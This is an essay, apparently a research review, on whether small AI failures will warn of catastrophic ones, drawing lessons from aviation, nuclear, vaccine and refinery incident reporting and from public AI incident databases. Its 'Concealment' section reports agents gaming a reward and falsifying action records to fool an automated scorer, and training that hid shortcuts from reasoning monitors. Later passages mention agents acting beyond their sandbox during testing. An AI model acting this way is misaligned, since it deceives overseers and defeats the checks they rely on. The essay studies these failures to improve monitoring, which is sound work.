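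Outsiders might first see a product far ahead of its rivals, or an attack that nobody had thought possible yet. Monitoring suffers mainly because every other warning goes out of date faster. If progress that used to take a year takes a month, a report that arrives six months late misses what would once have been six years of progress.

### Would weaker systems fail first?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings because they expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Inventing a method takes time, as does building products on it, and people and firms then have to change their habits before they use the products much. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand road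 trials only a little at a time. At that pace, a fault has time to appear while few people depend on the system.

One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in old records but couldn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet.

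They apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at unimportant ones. A robot that tries to steal paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible "would fail these earlier tests", they write, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

The AI Futures Project replies that this describes the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler" and producing violent abuse after an untested update. The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. This highly visible failure of a weaker system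 had little effect on how much people relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still makes the decision. When they wrote, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they name its speed as something to keep tracking. But they also concede that people don't always learn much from visible failures. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

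More seriously, the argument assumes that an organisation decides step by step how far to trust a system. That is a reasonable assumption for a hospital, and it makes early failures likely for careless agents in ordinary businesses. But it doesn't apply to someone using a chatbot for terrorism, who doesn't need anyone's trust. It may not apply to an AI company either, if researchers give a new model wide access to find out what it can do.

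Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people may fail to react to signs of danger, so small failures might not serve as a warning even if they came. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke filled a room where groups of three students were answering a questionnaire, and five of the eight groups didn't react. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people can leave without embarrassment when an alarm sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too.

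He argues that there will be signs but never a clear alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Experts can always say that an achievement only shows the task was easier than people thought, and this was partly true when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but two years later he helped build a working aeroplane.

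Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of a technology, but his argument also applies to incidents. Most near misses have an innocent explanation, such as a badly built test or a careless setting. He doesn't expect a bigger shock to help, because institutions that have mishandled obvious problems tend to mishandle the next one too.

One reader commented below the essay that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Perhaps institutions could also pick a signal in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train people to respond to it. Mandatory reporting can work this way, since nobody looks foolish for filing a report that the law requires. Ortega's written claims would also define in advance what counts as a warning sign. But they would determine only what triggers a report, whereas Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described an alarm and shown convincingly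 which work should wait for it.

The former cybersecurity chief agrees with much of this diagnosis and proposes a council of AI company experts and security officials. Each week, the council would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for them. A single White House official would be accountable for deciding what to do next, and could act while the experts still disagreed.

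Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems and adverse-event reporting whatever the future of AI turns out to be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject "the false comfort of prediction" and want institutions that can react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. That is a good plan if the first bad event leaves time to react. The AI Futures Project compares this approach with the response of some people in early 2020, who dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well outside China. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, adds that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

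### Concealment

All these arguments assume that people can recognise a failure when it happens. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has become one of the best places to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this text became less reliable. The developers wanted to penalise the model for finding ways to score well on a task without properly doing it, but the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

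*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

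Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by the same 26%. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Reading every transcript carefully would still have caught most of the shortcuts, but tracking suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half while it grew by a quarter. For early warning, this is worse than having no measure, because it would have reassured people at the wrong time.

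This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and the misbehaviour was minor. Training can remove the mention of a shortcut without the model planning anything, so the run doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. But companies could easily repeat the mistake. If they train a model not to write down every bad thought that a monitor finds, the monitor will find fewer of them whether or not behaviour improves. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

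A model's ability to control what it writes can also go unmeasured. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at this. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were fortunate that the agents wrote openly about cheating. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents aimed to tamper with the record of their actions so that an automated scorer would pass them. Yet they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, where a scorer with full access could have read the whole plan. One explanation the investigators offer is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on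 its models' reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to take account of who reads it. Google's run shows how different training might affect that openness.

Even so, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators caught only small and obvious trials, but METR warns that more extensive falsification might have been designed to be harder to detect. METR's automated search also missed some cases that people later found. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the scorer.

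These findings give little reason to expect so clear a warning from later agents. The investigators could reconstruct what had happened largely because the agents weren't trying to hide it from people, and later agents might try to. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Predicting what later agents will do would require answering both.

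Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its words, and better AI helps to detect deception as well as to commit it. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they will work on systems far more capable than humans. In the meantime, developers can check whether a monitor still works by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a fall in alerts reflects less misbehaviour or a monitor that misses more of it.

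### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. If the company was right, a warning system should catch jumps in capability like this one.

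Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

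Epoch AI attributes the disagreement to two faults in the earlier comparisons. Some used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on tests so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. The difference was clear on harder tests, some of which were published only after the announcement. The large improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview also happened inside Anthropic, so only the company could have measured it at the time.

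Testing revealed the jump before any public incident record did, because the public had not used the model. The closest thing to an incident record in Epoch's review is a count of serious software flaws at 21 organisations. The count exceeded its 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, after defenders had begun using the model to search for flaws. The rise is hard to interpret. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the defenders may have found more flaws partly because they were searching harder.

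But there had been earlier signs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated skills in 2025 models and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also cites a British government assessment that these capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had been tracking them since 2023 with progressively harder tests, and found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anyone who extended Epoch's trend line would have foreseen the danger, but would have expected a model this good at exploitation around November 2026, seven months later than it arrived.

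This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that weaker systems reveal a danger first, and Yudkowsky's prediction that people will argue about the warning signs. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin suggests that Mythos may mainly have drawn attention to things that were already becoming true, and adds that a straight-line trend can still cause a sudden jump in practical effects.

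The tests also covered only part of the danger. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Epoch AI knew of no public test of the ability to find flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. Evidence from real use was mixed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but in curl, a heavily checked and widely used program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two months after the announcement, Epoch still couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws than its predecessors.

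## What aviation, nuclear power, oil refining and medicine show

Decades of experience in other industries show that small failures often give warning of large ones, but the people who see them are frequently not the ones who need to know.

### A near miss at Dulles

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach without giving an altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the airport. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the captain had noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided that the clearance allowed the flight to go lower.

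Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They landed safely and realised afterwards that they had flown too low. They told the airline, because that January it had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. United spoke to the Dulles tower, went over the approach with several other pilots and sent all its crews a reminder. But the pilots it consulted had each read the chart correctly, and according to the NTSB the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA.

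TWA's pilots never heard about the incident. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), a history in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, states that the FAA learned of it but that there was no accepted method for telling other airlines. An article by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a blunter account, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA had known of the underlying confusion for years. The NTSB found that in 1967 the US Air Force had questioned the rules on approach clearances. TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice warning of possible misunderstandings, but cancelled it six months later, intending to put its contents into the handbooks. The FAA and the Air Force were still corresponding about the subject ten days after the crash.

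Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA, which had the power to punish them, set up its own reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, the programme received no reports in its first six months.

The FAA paid NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened on April 15, 1976. NASA removes names before it passes anything on, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People keep reporting when they can see that their reports are used. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the system's first 25 years, most emphasizes what happens after a report arrives. By the end of that period, NASA had sent about 4,000 alerts, was holding calls with the FAA twice a month about the most important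 new reports, and was mailing its bulletin to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others.

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says that reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. They grew because more people came to trust the system, not because flying had become ten times more dangerous. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. They can therefore reveal that crews sometimes descend too early, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. Before the TWA crash, a single report contained nearly everything the other airlines needed to know.

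### The valve that stuck twice

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The operators saw on a gauge that the water level was rising in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water, and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes somebody stopped the leak by closing a second valve, with no serious consequences.

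Both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, and Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed this one, investigated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found three separate people who had understood the danger:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly, "perhaps probable", have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel.
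- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the misleading gauge and sent the results to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer.

None of this reached the companies that ran the other reactors. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. An indicator light made the valve appear closed. The operators misread the water level, as the operators at Davis-Besse had, and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours and the core was badly damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

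The designer's warning was 13 months old by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident wrote that the warning had fallen "between the cracks". Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and the response was to install the indicator light, which showed only that a signal had gone to the valve.

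A notice to the power companies might still have failed. At Three Mile Island, technical analysts without a nuclear background sorted the reports about events at other plants and sometimes took months to pass one on. The person in the training department who received them often took several more months to read them. Operators got one two-hour class a year on the subject.

Cases like these make warnings look more obvious than they were. Investigators looked for earlier stuck valves because they knew that a stuck valve had damaged a reactor. In 1977 a stuck valve was one fault among many, and anyone reading reports had to decide which faults deserved attention. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described a similar problem in the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

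### Putting a number on a near miss

The NRC responded with the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a review committee had recommended a similar programme in 1978, before the accident, and the NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979. The first major report, covering 1969 to 1979, came out in June 1982.

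*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (NRC, 2024) describes how the NRC analyzes the reports that nuclear plants must send it when certain things go wrong. A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant that lists which safety systems would have to fail, one after another, before the core was damaged, and gives each a probability of failing. They mark everything that failed as failed, but leave equipment that worked at its usual probability of failure, because it might not have worked. The model then calculates the probability of core damage given what went wrong, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

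In a simplified example with invented numbers, a storm cuts off a plant's power. Each of the plant's two diesel generators fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, the remaining cooling fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator had been out of service for maintenance when the storm hit, the probability would be 1/50 × 1/10, or 2 in 1,000, which is 50 times as high. In both cases a generator starts and nobody is hurt, so a count of incidents would treat the two storms as equal.

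An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, although the cut-off is higher for some events. If the probability is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant precursor" and the NRC has to tell Congress. The analysts also assess faults discovered when nothing else had gone wrong, such as a generator that had been broken for three months. They calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that time, and apply the same basic cut-offs.

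The programme estimates the earlier model's escalation probability separately for each event. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, so the programme builds its estimates from those rates and doesn't need a record of meltdowns.

On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds of more than 100 miles an hour hit Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa, and damaged all six of its outside power sources. Both diesel generators worked, though debris clogged a strainer in the water supply to one of them and the operators bypassed it. Outside power came back about 25 hours later. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the probability of core damage, given what happened, at 8 in 10,000. In the most likely sequence, which accounts for about 35% of that probability, both generators fail, two cooling systems then fail, and nobody can restore power within half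 an hour.

The plant also had portable pumps and generators in reserve. It didn't use them, but without them the estimate would have been about ten times as high, well into the "significant" range. The estimate depends on judgements such as how often the portable equipment would fail. Experience with it was limited, so the analysts assumed that it would fail three times as often as permanently installed machines.

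The inspectors had found no violation of more than minor significance. A reporting system limited to broken rules and injuries would have recorded almost nothing. But the NRC held a public webinar and sent other plants a notice, *IN 2021-03* (2021), with the main conclusions of the analysis, a step nobody took after Davis-Besse.

The programme also shows that a count of events is a poor measure of risk. In 2024 the NRC received 165 reports and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, but two of them, including the one at Duane Arnold, made up about 65% of the total risk.

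Analysts can find only the routes to disaster that their model contains. Most plant models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. The models have covered earthquakes at every plant only since December 2017. But the programme suggests that reactor operators have learned something. In June 1985 a relief valve at Davis-Besse again failed to close properly, during a much worse breakdown that the NRC rates at 1 in 100. This time the operators closed the second valve and used the emergency pumps to add water.

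### RotaShield

Drug regulators can often wait for harm to appear, because a side effect that hurts one patient in thousands will recur. In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance.

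By early July 1999, the national system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence, because about 51 in every 100,000 infants get it each year. Only 12 of the reported cases fell within that week, slightly fewer than expected if the vaccine were harmless.

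The 12 reported cases worried the CDC because doctors don't report every case, so the true number was probably much higher. The timing was also suspicious, because 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of their three doses, and coincidental cases should have been spread more evenly across the doses. This wasn't proof, since doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when the illness follows it closely. Early comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants in California and Minnesota also suggested that the vaccine was responsible, but they included too few cases to be conclusive. The CDC recommended on July 16 that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

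Murphy and colleagues (2001) compared infants who had developed the condition with similar infants who hadn't, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the trials would have produced only about one extra case, which nobody could have distinguished from chance. The 1.5 million doses must have reached at least half a million infants, which at the same rate means at least 50 extra cases. So the 15 reports were probably a small share of the real total, but they were still enough to reveal the problem.

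Doctors report a much larger share of some harms than of others. Rosenthal and Chen estimated in 1995 that the same kind of vaccine reporting picked up 72% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Serious and unusual harms are much more likely to be noticed, which is encouraging for early warning as long as those harms are survivable.

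Monitoring detected the harm from the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in about ten months, but the warning consisted of sick babies, some of whom needed surgery. The method worked because very many infants received the same product, each case was a small part of the total harm, and the same injury kept happening until somebody saw the pattern. It can't warn of a harm whose first occurrence is the catastrophe. The RotaShield case did improve the tests for later products. The trials of the two rotavirus vaccines that replaced it each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, because the companies now knew which rare injury to look for.

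### Texas City and Heinrich's ratio

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were hurt.

The refinery's recorded injury rate, the measure that managers followed most closely, was very low in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, concluded in 2007 that this rate had given BP a false picture of how well it was preventing fires, explosions and leaks. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, reached much the same conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries.

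The Board found better evidence in eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack and in abnormally high liquid levels in the tower during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated these events. Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed the workforce and reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident.

The belief that few minor injuries mean a low risk of disaster goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he stated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers later drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many inferred that reducing the number of less serious accidents would also reduce the number of major injuries.

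Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, has been one of the ratio's most persistent critics. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records have not been found, and insurance files seem unlikely to have given a reliable count of accidents in which nobody was hurt. The proportions also vary. Heinrich's ratio implies that about 9% of accidents cause minor injuries, but the figure was 18% in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite.

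A more serious problem is that the triangle mixes accidents with different causes. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and three overfilled towers a year, and one overfill in 100 ends in an explosion. If managers halve the number of slips by installing better handrails, total incidents fall from 303 to 153, but the chance of an explosion stays at about 3% a year. If overfills rise from three to six instead, the total goes up by only 1%, while the chance of an explosion nearly doubles.

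It is still true that, among events with the same cause, harmless ones are usually far more common than disastrous ones, so they are worth finding and investigating. The releases from the stack at Texas City were precursors of the explosion, but cut fingers and twisted ankles were not. Fewer wrong answers from chatbots would therefore not be evidence that AI agents have become less likely to break out of their restrictions.

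### Nine industries compared

To find incident reporting designs that might suit AI, Wei and Heim compared nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond the kind of independent database that AI mostly relies on.

Mandatory reporting usually covers serious harm that has already happened, such as a death in hospital or an aircraft collision, and the reports go to a regulator. It can bring in a lot of information. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim found that medical device manufacturers submitted about 90% of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database because the law required them to. Another found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because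 the companies became more careful.

Companies also look for ways around such laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In another case, car makers answered a regulator's questions about defects with denials and confusing language, and one later recalled its cars for the fault it had denied. Wei and Heim conclude that vague definitions make it easier to avoid reporting.

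Reports of near misses mostly come through voluntary systems. The people who see near misses are often pilots, nurses or technicians rather than companies, and it makes little sense to punish someone for reporting an event that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim found that one organisation seldom manages both to learn from reports and to punish the people responsible, because people who fear punishment stop reporting. Industries that want both usually run a separate system for each. Regulators may also not want to hear about problems that reflect badly on them.

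Anonymity matters most for individuals who might lose their jobs. Companies that report under a legal duty usually have to give their names, although the regulator may keep them confidential. Protection from lawsuits can matter as much as anonymity. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

Reporting can become nearly complete when many people can see the same event. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim note that at least ten sources besides the main one had contributed reports, and the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The Federal Railroad Administration had less success when it copied ASRS. It had NASA run the system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some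 of those left because they thought it achieved little.

Reports are harder to learn from when the information is spread across too many places. Twenty-two federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them overlapping. Wei and Heim consider follow-up on reports immature in AI, which has no agreed methods for investigating incidents or even classifying them.

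It is unclear whether AI can copy aviation's voluntary reporting system. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to reveal technical details. Some of the FAA's other programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The close relationship between the FAA and the airlines might also look like regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The comparison with other industries doesn't weigh the costs of these systems against their benefits, so it is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about how much one would achieve.

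### Which conditions AI meets

The useful warnings in aviation, nuclear power and medicine were all smaller instances of the real hazard. Careless AI agents and widespread faults also give such warnings, but a model that suddenly becomes able to help with a weapon may not.

A warning also has to stay relevant. The type of relief valve that stuck at Davis-Besse was still in use two years later, and one plant's near miss was evidence about every plant with the same design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a failure at one customer is even stronger evidence about the others. But the company may replace the model within months, and it may not know whether the new one has the same fault.

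The NRC could judge how close Duane Arnold had come to disaster because it had a list of the plant's safeguards and a failure rate for each. AI developers could measure failure rates for some of their own safeguards, for example by testing monitors on planted misbehaviour. Estimates based on those rates become much less reliable if a model or an attacker is trying to get past the safeguards, because an adversary, unlike a storm, may wait until one of them is out of service.

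Aviation relied on people to report their own mistakes even when they were afraid to. AI providers depend on this less, because their logs record what a hosted model did whether or not anyone admits it. They still need employees to recognise a serious event and raise it, and managers to let the information leave the company. A warning could easily fail to pass between two AI companies that run similar agents and compete for the same customers, as it failed to pass from United to TWA.

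AI has a clear advantage in response time, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off the same day. The CDC needed months to establish that RotaShield might be dangerous, and Babcock & Wilcox could not have replaced every valve overnight. However, a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) can warn people but cannot recall the copies they have already downloaded.

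## Public databases of AI incidents

American nuclear plants must report certain failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but most companies that use AI have no such duty. So outsiders who want to know what is going wrong rely mainly on public databases, which depend on journalists.

### How an event becomes an entry

A small group of volunteers supplies much of the material for the AI Incident Database. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, although some set up alerts or search for cases.

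The OECD's monitor starts from articles that a news service, Event Registry, has grouped by event. Articles that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so a death and the lawsuit that follows it may count as two incidents. The monitor also includes stories about general patterns that don't describe any particular event.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's entries by severity, cause and type of risk. It doesn't look for events itself, so it lacks any that the database has missed.

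Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between an event and a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half the events reaching each filter passed it, 1 in 64 would enter the database. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media passes all six filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably never enters the database.

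Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and points out that growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event to report. Every case also came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none included a child's own account.

Companies' public filings do little to fill the gaps in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors. For half of the 1,901 matched incidents, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

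The databases treat near misses differently, as two entries from the summer of 2026 show. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* concerns agents that took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet while UK AISI was testing them. The editors accepted it although nobody had identified any real-world harm. They could because UK AISI had published a report and newspapers had covered it.

The OECD's entry on similar events, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), has a machine-written summary that describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking outside companies. The machine-written explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident because "no realized harm or incident is described". Anyone who searched the monitor only for incidents would miss the entry.

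### What the rising counts could mean

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly total up to then. By October it listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards.

The AI Incident Database has kept growing too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton's August 2026 roundup lists 148 for May to July. The roundups group incidents by when editors added them, not by when they happened. The UK AISI incident, for example, began on July 26, but its number, 1633, is higher than any the editors had used by the end of that month.

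Different databases often describe the same events. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC as they stood in September 2026. After removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had caused no harm, they had 9,001 incidents spanning more than ten years.

More use, more news coverage and more harm per use can all raise the number of recorded incidents. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of weekly users in 2025 was about 2.6 times that in 2024. The AI Incident Database's annual count grew by a factor of only 1.55, which would mean about 40% fewer incidents per user. But this calculation is too crude to show that AI became safer, because many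 entries concern deepfakes or cars and the share of incidents that reach the news may have changed.

The effect of news coverage is harder to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases the number of reports, but reporters lose interest in failures that have become routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which might only mean that other AI news has grown faster.

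The databases can also generate news coverage. Abraham and colleagues report that a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Surveys do not depend on news coverage. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those organisations that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The systems may have become worse, but the organisations may also have used AI more or become better at noticing failures.

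### Dividing harm by use

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts define and group incidents in different ways | Start from one precisely worded question |
| A more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Missing data can look like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and decline to answer if it is too weak |
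| Totals are sensitive to reporting bias | Compare two periods, so that a constant bias cancels out |

Each question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Analysts use direct measurements if they exist. If not, they combine indirect sources or, failing that, ask experts for a range. They give up if the experts can't agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. The result shows whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. The harm is "escalating" if both are rising, for example, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.

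In one example, they estimate how often chatbots mishandle conversations with Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use, they calculate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they give "mitigating" a 59% probability and "escalating" 10%, with the rest unclassifiable.

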